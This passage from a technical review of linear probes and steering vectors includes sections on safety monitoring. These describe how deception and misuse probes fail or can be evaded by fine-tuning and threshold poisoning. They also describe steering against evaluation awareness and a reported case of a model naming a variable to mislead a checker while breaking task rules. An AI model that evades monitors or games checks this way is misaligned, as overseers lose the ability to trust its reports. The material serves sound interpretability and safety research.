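One explanation for many successful probes is that activations have enough dimensions to make almost any label readable. An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector. If a dataset uses 3,000 different tokens and the vectors have 4,096 dimensions, a linear function can almost certainly fit any labeling of the tokens. A linear probe can therefore recover each token's usual part of speech, or whether it names an animal, from an untrained network.

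The probe would also work on new sentences made of the same words, so success on held-out sentences doesn't rule this explanation out. Success in deep layers doesn't rule it out either, because the residual stream carries each token's vector to deeper layers even when all the weights are random. Untrained attention layers also mix in the vectors of other tokens, which may be enough for a probe to tell French from Spanish, since the two languages mostly use different words.

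This deflationary account predicts that a linear probe can read a concept, but makes no prediction about whether the concept can be controlled. An untrained model writes random tokens, and adding a probe's weights to its activations won't make it write Spanish. After training, a probe can still read the labels whether or not the later layers use them.

To measure how much the model's training contributes to a probe's accuracy, one can train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the results. This complements a control task, which keeps the model and randomizes the labels. The architecture alone doesn't explain every result. Wu, Zhao and Chen's probes could predict the location of a city that was absent from the probes' training data, but random token vectors contain no information about that location apart from clues in spelling. Random vectors also can't explain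 why steering works.

### Word vectors and small recurrent networks

Linear structure doesn't require a residual stream. The "king" and "queen" regularity from 2013 came from the word vectors of a recurrent network, and a table of word vectors has no residual stream. The regularity is still compatible with the broader idea that reading representations with linear operations favors linear encodings, because the network multiplied those vectors by a matrix.

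Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clear exception. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which keep one state vector and update it at each step, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. Representing every symbol in every position separately would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions. These networks gave each symbol one direction and used the length of the vector along it to mark the symbol's position.

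In simplified form, the state after the sequence a, b, c might be

h = e_a + 0.1e_b + 0.01e_c.

The network outputs a, the largest term, and receives it back as its next input. It then subtracts e_a, which leaves b as the largest term, and so on. A linear probe can't remove terms one at a time like this. If a probe gives e_b a score of 1 and the other symbols 0, its output is 0.1 when b is second, 1 when b is first and 1.1 when b is both. No threshold can detect whether b is second, because it would have to separate 0.1 and 1.1 from 0 and 1. In the experiment, neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover the sequence in one step.

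The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three interventions. The first two search for the part of the state that holds one symbol or one pair of neighboring symbols, then copy that part from another run. The third adds the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position.

| State size | Copy one symbol's part | Copy a pair's part | Add a scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
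| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Csordás and colleagues present the small networks as a counterexample to the claim that all representations are linear. However, changing the second symbol from b to d means adding the fixed vector 0.1(e_d − e_b), whatever the rest of the sequence contains. These networks therefore appear to allow linear control even though linear decoding fails.

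Their architecture seems to be responsible. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of the same small sizes without feeding each output back in, the networks did store symbols in separate linear subspaces. The feedback gives a network several steps to decode its state, so its code doesn't have to be readable in a single linear step. The task is tiny and suits this kind of decoding unusually well, since the network always needs the symbols in order. Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers and state-space models could learn similar codes, but didn't test this.

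### State-space and hybrid models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using attention over earlier tokens. Early results suggested that the usual interpretability tools also work on them. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fine-tuned Mamba and a similar transformer to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob. Difference-in-means probes identified the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer.

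Steering was somewhat weaker in the recurrent models. Across seven behaviors, it changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer, and it had little effect on refusal or flattery in either. Paulo and colleagues could also steer through the recurrent state. They computed a state vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it once to RWKV's state before the response, and the model wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because steering the residual stream already changes the state. Mamba and RWKV still have residual streams between their layers, so these experiments tested steering without attention but not without the additive structure.

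The state itself offers a second test, because a Mamba layer also writes to it by addition and reads it through a matrix. In outline,

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.

These matrices, however, can depend on the current token, so the rate at which the memory fades and the direction the layer reads can both change from one token to the next.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the J-lens to the residual stream and the recurrent state in three generations of Mamba. They looked for intermediate concepts, such as Seattle in a question about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands. In Mamba-2, the J-lens recovered these concepts better from the recurrent state than from the residual stream in all six kinds of task. For arithmetic with several operations, it scored 0.795 on the recurrent state and 0.460 on the residual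 stream, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Control did not improve correspondingly. Wang and Reid edited activations along the difference between two concepts' directions, with a strength that depended on the activation. This often made a model name the new concept, even when they edited only the state, but it worked less well when the model had to use the concept. For example, if a question about a language depends on an unstated country, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. In such tasks, the models often wrote the new concept itself, here "Mexico", instead. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone could produce the intended answer, but sometimes not when the residual stream was edited too.

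Other work on Mamba shows that the state isn't always easy to read. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) trained linear probes to recover a person's profession from the state after the model had read a list of people. The probes were more accurate, starting in earlier layers, when the list flagged the relevant entry, and the model's own accuracy varied in the same way. A recurrent model has to select what to store before it receives the question, so decodability depends on what it stored as well as on how later layers read the state.

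*Lost in State Space* (2026) found that the states for different inputs in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The output projection preserved information that probes couldn't read from the raw state. The probes may have failed partly for a practical reason, since amplifying such small differences takes very large weights, which a penalty on large weights would prevent.

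There is less recent evidence on control. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 8.27% on six benchmarks, but its "steering" multiplies selected activations by 2 or 5 rather than adding a vector for a concept. For hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers build the query and the attention layers use it to look up the answer. A vector that changes this query could change the answer without resembling the answer, much as function vectors do.

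### Separating architecture from objective

Neither kind of explanation is sufficient alone. When Csordás and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the network, the code changed from linear to nonlinear. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, listed in the survey by Lee and colleagues, made the opposite comparison by examining different relations within the same models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, had linear representations, while rarer ones, such as company and CEO, did not. The architecture was the same for both, so the difference must have come from the relations or the training data.

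Comparing published models can't settle how much each factor contributes. As Wang and Reid point out, such models also differ in training, size and ability. A better experiment would train several transformers on the same text with the same loss and change one component at a time:

- In one version, a small nonlinear network would process the residual stream before each layer's input matrix. Layers would then no longer need a linear code. If the middle layers stayed just as linear, linear reading between layers would not be the cause.
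- In another, the layers would stay as they are, but a nonlinear function would replace the dot product λ(x)·γ(y) at the output. If the middle layers then lost their linear structure, it must have depended on the output step.

For each version, researchers would test probes on words absent from the probes' training and measure how much they outperform the same probes on an untrained copy. They would also search for the best steering vector at each layer, including by direct optimization, and compare concepts the model needs for its predictions with concepts it doesn't. The architectural account predicts that fixed vectors will control only concepts that later layers respond to, even if probes can read the other concepts too.

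## Which property monitoring, steering, erasure and auditing need

A concept that probes can read but fixed vectors can't control is a problem for only some safety tools. A company that wants to block requests for malware needs to recognize them, not control the concept, but one that wants its model to flatter users less needs a vector that changes the model's answers. The table lists the claim behind each use of a vector and what goes wrong when the vector can read the concept but not control it, or the reverse.

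| Use | Claim | Property needed | If only the other property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | High scores accompany the behavior on the inputs met in use | Decodability | The vector can cause the behavior but doesn't detect it when it occurs naturally |
| Steering | Adding the vector changes the behavior and little else | Control | The vector detects the behavior but doesn't change it |
| Erasure | The model can no longer act on the concept | Control, tested by removal | Probes can no longer find the concept, but the behavior remains |
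| Auditing by steering | The behavior changed because the concept did | Control that is specific to the concept | The concept is present but may not affect the behavior |
| Claims about beliefs or intentions | An internal state tracks something and guides behavior | Both | The state is a by-product, or the push has no natural counterpart |

### Probes as monitors

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes to detect deceptive responses from a language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that the probes separated deceptive responses from ordinary control responses with an AUROC above 0.998. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the control responses, the probes missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

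Even with such low error rates, most flags can be false. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, the probe would flag 96 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. It could still select responses for a person or a slower classifier to check.

Google has put probes of this kind into its Gemini models to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They set the thresholds so that the probes rarely flag ordinary prompts. The table gives error rates in percent. The last row gives the results for a language model that reads and classifies each prompt.

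| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 14.15 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
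| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 |

The first linear probe scores every token and averages the scores over the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ.

The long prompts are mostly harmless code and run to around 900,000 tokens. If 100 tokens of a malicious request score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The second probe is trained the same way but uses the highest value of a moving average over recent tokens. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the harmful request was linearly decodable from nearby tokens, and averaging over the whole prompt had hidden it. However, a long prompt gives the moving average many chances to reach a high value, which may be why this probe flagged 13.55% of the ordinary ones.

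The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, weights the tokens by attention, and takes the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. It missed 42.46% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

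Kramár and colleagues judge their probes by these errors, which is the right test for this purpose because the request is harmful whatever the later layers do with the information. A good steering vector could not replace a probe, because some vectors, such as function vectors, can cause a behavior without resembling the activations that normally accompany it.

### When the model changes and the probe stays the same

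A company may update a model but keep the probe and threshold it chose for the old version. Shire and Kim tested this on 16 updates of public models, setting each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of their 18 main comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

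AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the threshold failed, so it would not have revealed the failure. It measures only how often harmful prompts score above harmless ones, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update then raises the scores of all prompts, both harmful and harmless, by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15% of the harmless ones. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Using the new mean and standard deviation, Shire and Kim accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved.

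Rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts and resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% without new labels. But an attacker can raise the threshold by slipping high-scoring harmful prompts into the stored set. In a set of 1,000, only ten prompts should score above the threshold, so ten harmful ones are enough to push it up to their level. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

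Testing whether the model uses the probe's direction would not have prevented these errors, because a direction can remain causally important while the scores along it shift. Such a test is more useful when a monitor has learned a correlate of its target. If most of the lies in a training set are about money, the probe may detect money instead of lying. New test data can expose this, but researchers may not know which data to collect. They can also intervene on the direction, since removing a direction for money shouldn't make the model more honest.

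Whether the model uses a probe's direction can also matter when the inputs change. A direction that the model uses to construct a lie should still be active when the model lies in the same way about something new, whereas a probe that relies on the topic may fail. But the model might lie by a different mechanism in the new setting, so a causal test on the old inputs doesn't guarantee that the probe will transfer.

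Further training poses the most serious problem. Shire and Kim cite earlier work in which a small fine-tuning update taught a model to edit its activations along the monitored direction, which lowered the monitor's detection rate. If a behavior doesn't depend on the direction a probe reads, training can remove the signal and leave the behavior unchanged. They also cite a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUROC, but this didn't guarantee that the models still refused such requests.

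### One persona vector for two jobs

A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control such traits. To compute one, researchers instruct a model to express the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activation over the second set of responses from the average over the first. They monitor the trait by taking the vector's dot product with an activation, and control it by adding the vector to the activation.

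Evidence that the vector works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests reading. A language model wrote system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that called for a trait at five levels of intensity, with five prompts per level. The persona scores rose roughly linearly with the level. This shows that the vector can measure how strongly the instructions call for a trait. A monitor would also have to detect flattery when nothing in the prompt asks for it or hints at it.

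*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tests both uses in economic games. It records the dot product at layer 20, the tested model's choice in the game, such as how many dollars it shared, and a language model judge's rating of how strongly each response expressed the trait. Steering is also applied at layer 20, and adding the vector there automatically raises the dot product, just as RAPTOR's steering raised its own probe's score. Only the ratings and choices are therefore real evidence of control. In *PERSONA* (2026), three language models from different organizations rated the same steered responses, and in all three sets of ratings, trait expression increased strongly with steering strength. One judge's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but ratings of one trait don't measure side effects on other behavior.

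Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed vectors for 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak without steering and rose by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale when steered. Another 24 scored at least 70 without steering and gained little, and one was weak and stayed weak. The results for the 24 don't show whether the vectors control those traits, because Zeng and colleagues only added the vectors and the traits had little room to rise. Subtracting the vectors would have been a better test.

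A trait can also seem uncontrollable because nobody can compute its vector. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write examples of evil responses, so there was nothing to average. But a vector from a fine-tuned version made the original model express the trait. The original model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning.

For steering, success on the target trait isn't enough. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined a method that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination (making up facts) and added the hallucination vector at different strengths.

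Between runs without the vector and runs at its highest strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B, and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Hallucination remained at 70% or more in all three models. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed within each set of runs, so a test of capability alone would have missed the effect on refusals.

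Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more than hallucination. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may simply have blocked part of what the models learned. Random vectors of the same length might have done the same, but the study didn't test any. Each result also comes from a single run.

The side effects of the sycophancy vector were smaller and less consistent. In Llama, attacks succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%), while compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another (from 8.5% to about 6.5%). Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models during generation. This almost eliminated both traits, and at least 89% of the text stayed coherent in five of the six cases. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama, coherence fell to 40%.

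### Removing every linear reading

Concept erasure can be used to protect privacy, for example by preventing anyone from inferring a person's sex from stored embeddings, or to stop a model from acting on the concept. Only the privacy goal is about whether the concept can be read.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, presents a method with an exact guarantee. If the mean activation is the same for every value of a concept, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. The converse is also true. The guarantee follows from Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the average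 score is the same for every class, so guessing that score for every input does at least as well as the probe.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·z)] z, with w = C⁻¹z,

where μ is the mean activation, C the covariance matrix and z the difference in means. So LEACE uses a reading vector, w, to measure the concept and a writing vector, z, to remove it.

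Suppose that Spanish and formality in the example are independent and have mean 0. Then w and z point along b₁ and a₁ respectively, and LEACE turns f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ into f₂a₂, which leaves formality intact. An ordinary orthogonal projection that removes the component along a₁ gives (0, 0.8f₂). This also contains no information about f₁, but a later layer that reads b₁ gets −0.6f₂, so its reading for Spanish is lower on formal texts.

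The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear decoders. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every French text and 1 or −1, equally often, for Spanish texts. The means match, but two neurons can compute the coordinate's absolute value and recover the language perfectly. *LEACE* acknowledges that erasure rules out use of a concept only if the probes are expressive enough relative to the model, and linear probes are much less expressive than transformer layers.

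*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. For example, suppose every French text scores 0, while nine in ten Spanish texts score 1 and the rest score −9. Both averages are 0, so cross-entropy training gains nothing from the score. But a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of the texts correctly if the two languages are equally common.

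An experiment in *LEACE* shows that behavior can survive erasure. The researchers removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, so that logistic regression could no longer recover it. They then predicted each person's profession and compared the share of correct predictions for women and men within each profession. With the original profession classifier, erasure reduced the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

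One possible reason is that LEACE equalizes means over the whole dataset and not within each profession. Women might score higher than men along some direction among nurses but lower among surgeons. These differences can cancel overall and still affect predictions about nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from a constraint that applies separately within each class of the task.

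LEACE also allows a cleaner version of Elazar and colleagues' removal experiment on BERT. In the new test, their procedure deleted 360 dimensions without fully erasing part of speech, while LEACE erased it by deleting only 17. Erasure affected word prediction little up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, although probes decoded part of speech best from earlier layers.

Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can reconstruct it, so the researchers erased part of speech from the input to every layer in turn. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the language-modeling loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded part of speech. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so the estimated importance of a concept depends on how much else the eraser destroys.

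### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Auditors can check for this by steering against evaluation awareness and seeing whether behavior gets worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes this check on 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Without steering, the model mentioned in over 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files.

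The researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features related to fiction, simulation or suspicious content, and four were differences between prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting each one made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1 to 5% of scenarios and in 8 to 9% at most.

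As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features, which produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen features did. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the largest effects of the chosen features. The control is less informative for the four prompt vectors, because the random features matched the length of the chosen autoencoder features but not that of the prompt vectors. A rate of 1% is one action in 100 scenarios, which could be chance.

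Comparison with random vectors can't establish that the effect is specific to evaluation awareness. A vector that combined awareness with ethical conduct would also pass this comparison, because subtracting it would make the model less ethical whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, since neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behavior. A more direct check would be to subtract the same vectors in realistic tasks where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If its conduct worsened just as much there, awareness would be a poor explanation for the effect.

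Other results in the card also limit the conclusion. In scenarios about financial crime, misaligned actions stayed at 0%. In one example from the main set, the steered model deleted files without any written reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic suggests that steering may have impaired its reasoning. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, generated without steering, four of the features only weakly distinguished aligned from misaligned responses. The evidence that these features can change behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that they explain why behavior varies without steering.

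Anthropic used a better control in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It made the random vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", just as it had made the awareness vectors. Subtracting the awareness vectors from an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with human misuse. The random vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The awareness vectors had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation, so the result doesn't support a general claim that the model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

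In another experiment in that card, the model was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Steering against a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the search because the model carried out the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the same feature also reduced it, because the model refused more often. An auditor who recorded only how often the model searched would see a reduction in both cases and miss that the reasons differed.

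Conclusions about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Anthropic reports that "the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training", the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This finding is about autoencoder features in a study of misaligned actions, and Anthropic's card gives no figures for how often or how much the effects changed. It is a good reason to repeat steering tests after further training, but it isn't evidence that deployed probes stop detecting what they were trained to detect. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering towards or away from test awareness affected safety differently in different models.

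### Claims about what a model believes or intends

Claiming that a model believes it is being tested requires both linear decodability and linear causal control. The reading should be high in tests, including ones that never mention testing, and low in real use. Changing the state should also change behavior in a way the belief would explain. On its own, a high reading may reflect words that often appear in tests, and a successful intervention may push the activations into a state that never occurs naturally.

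One case in the Mythos Preview card has only the first kind of evidence. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and defined an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Anthropic's activation verbalizer, which turns activations into descriptions in words, described the variable as a trick to mislead an automated checker. The model never wrote this down. The description fits the behavior well, but Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the internal state affected the output.

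The reading also needs supporting evidence. Anthropic's difference-in-means probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, although both clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. Agreement between two readings makes an error in either less likely, but both could still be detecting something the later layers don't use.

Even if a vector has both properties, it may be unclear whose state it measures. Anthropic's emotion probes predict behavior, and steering with them shifts behavior in the expected direction. But they respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including users and fictional people. A high reading for fear may therefore mean that the model is writing about someone who is afraid. To attribute the emotion to the assistant, researchers would have to distinguish the assistant from the other characters.

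### Whether a safety probe should pass a necessity test

One proposal sets a stricter standard for every safety probe. Before anyone relies on a probe, researchers would remove its direction from the model's activations and check that the behavior it is meant to detect becomes less common.

The best argument for the proposal is that a failed test gives early warning that further training could disable the monitor. If a deceptive model remains just as deceptive after the direction is removed, training could remove the direction too, and the monitor would stop raising alarms while the deception continued.

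But a detector can be excellent even if the information it reads doesn't cause harmful behavior. Gemini's misuse probes detect what the user is asking for, and removing that information from the model might leave it just as willing to help. It might even make the model more willing, if the model refuses only when it recognizes the harm. A test that requires harmful behavior to drop when the information is removed would then reject a useful monitor.

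A useful direction can also fail because the model has a second copy of the information, or because the direction is impure. Suppose a behavior depends on the first coordinate of an activation, but the difference in means is (1, 3) because the training data also contain a strong correlate in the second. Removing this direction from the activation (1, 0) leaves

(1, 0) − 0.1 × (1, 3) = (0.9, −0.3),

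so 90% of the cause survives. The failure shows that this vector is a poor way to remove the behavior. It doesn't show that the layer contains no better one, or that the probe makes many mistakes on the inputs it will meet.

A model may still be able to evade a probe that passes the test. The probe's score falls whenever the activation moves by a vector v with w·v < 0. If the output hardly responds to one such v, the model can lower the score and behave as before, even if removing w would have changed its behavior. Shafran and Geva's causal probes should make this evasion harder because their weights are confined to directions the output responds to.

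The necessity test therefore makes sense for claims about mechanism, and as a warning sign when training may act against a monitor. For a probe on a fixed model, error rates on realistic inputs are more informative, provided someone remeasures them after every update. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the update tried to hide one category of harmful prompts at a time from the probe. This worked for one of the three categories, in three of five training runs, and neither AUROC nor an estimate of the false-positive rate revealed it. A check on labeled harmful prompts from all three categories detected every case, without testing whether the model used the probe's direction. Shire and Kim added this check only after seeing the attack succeed, so it has not yet been shown to work against an attacker who expects it.
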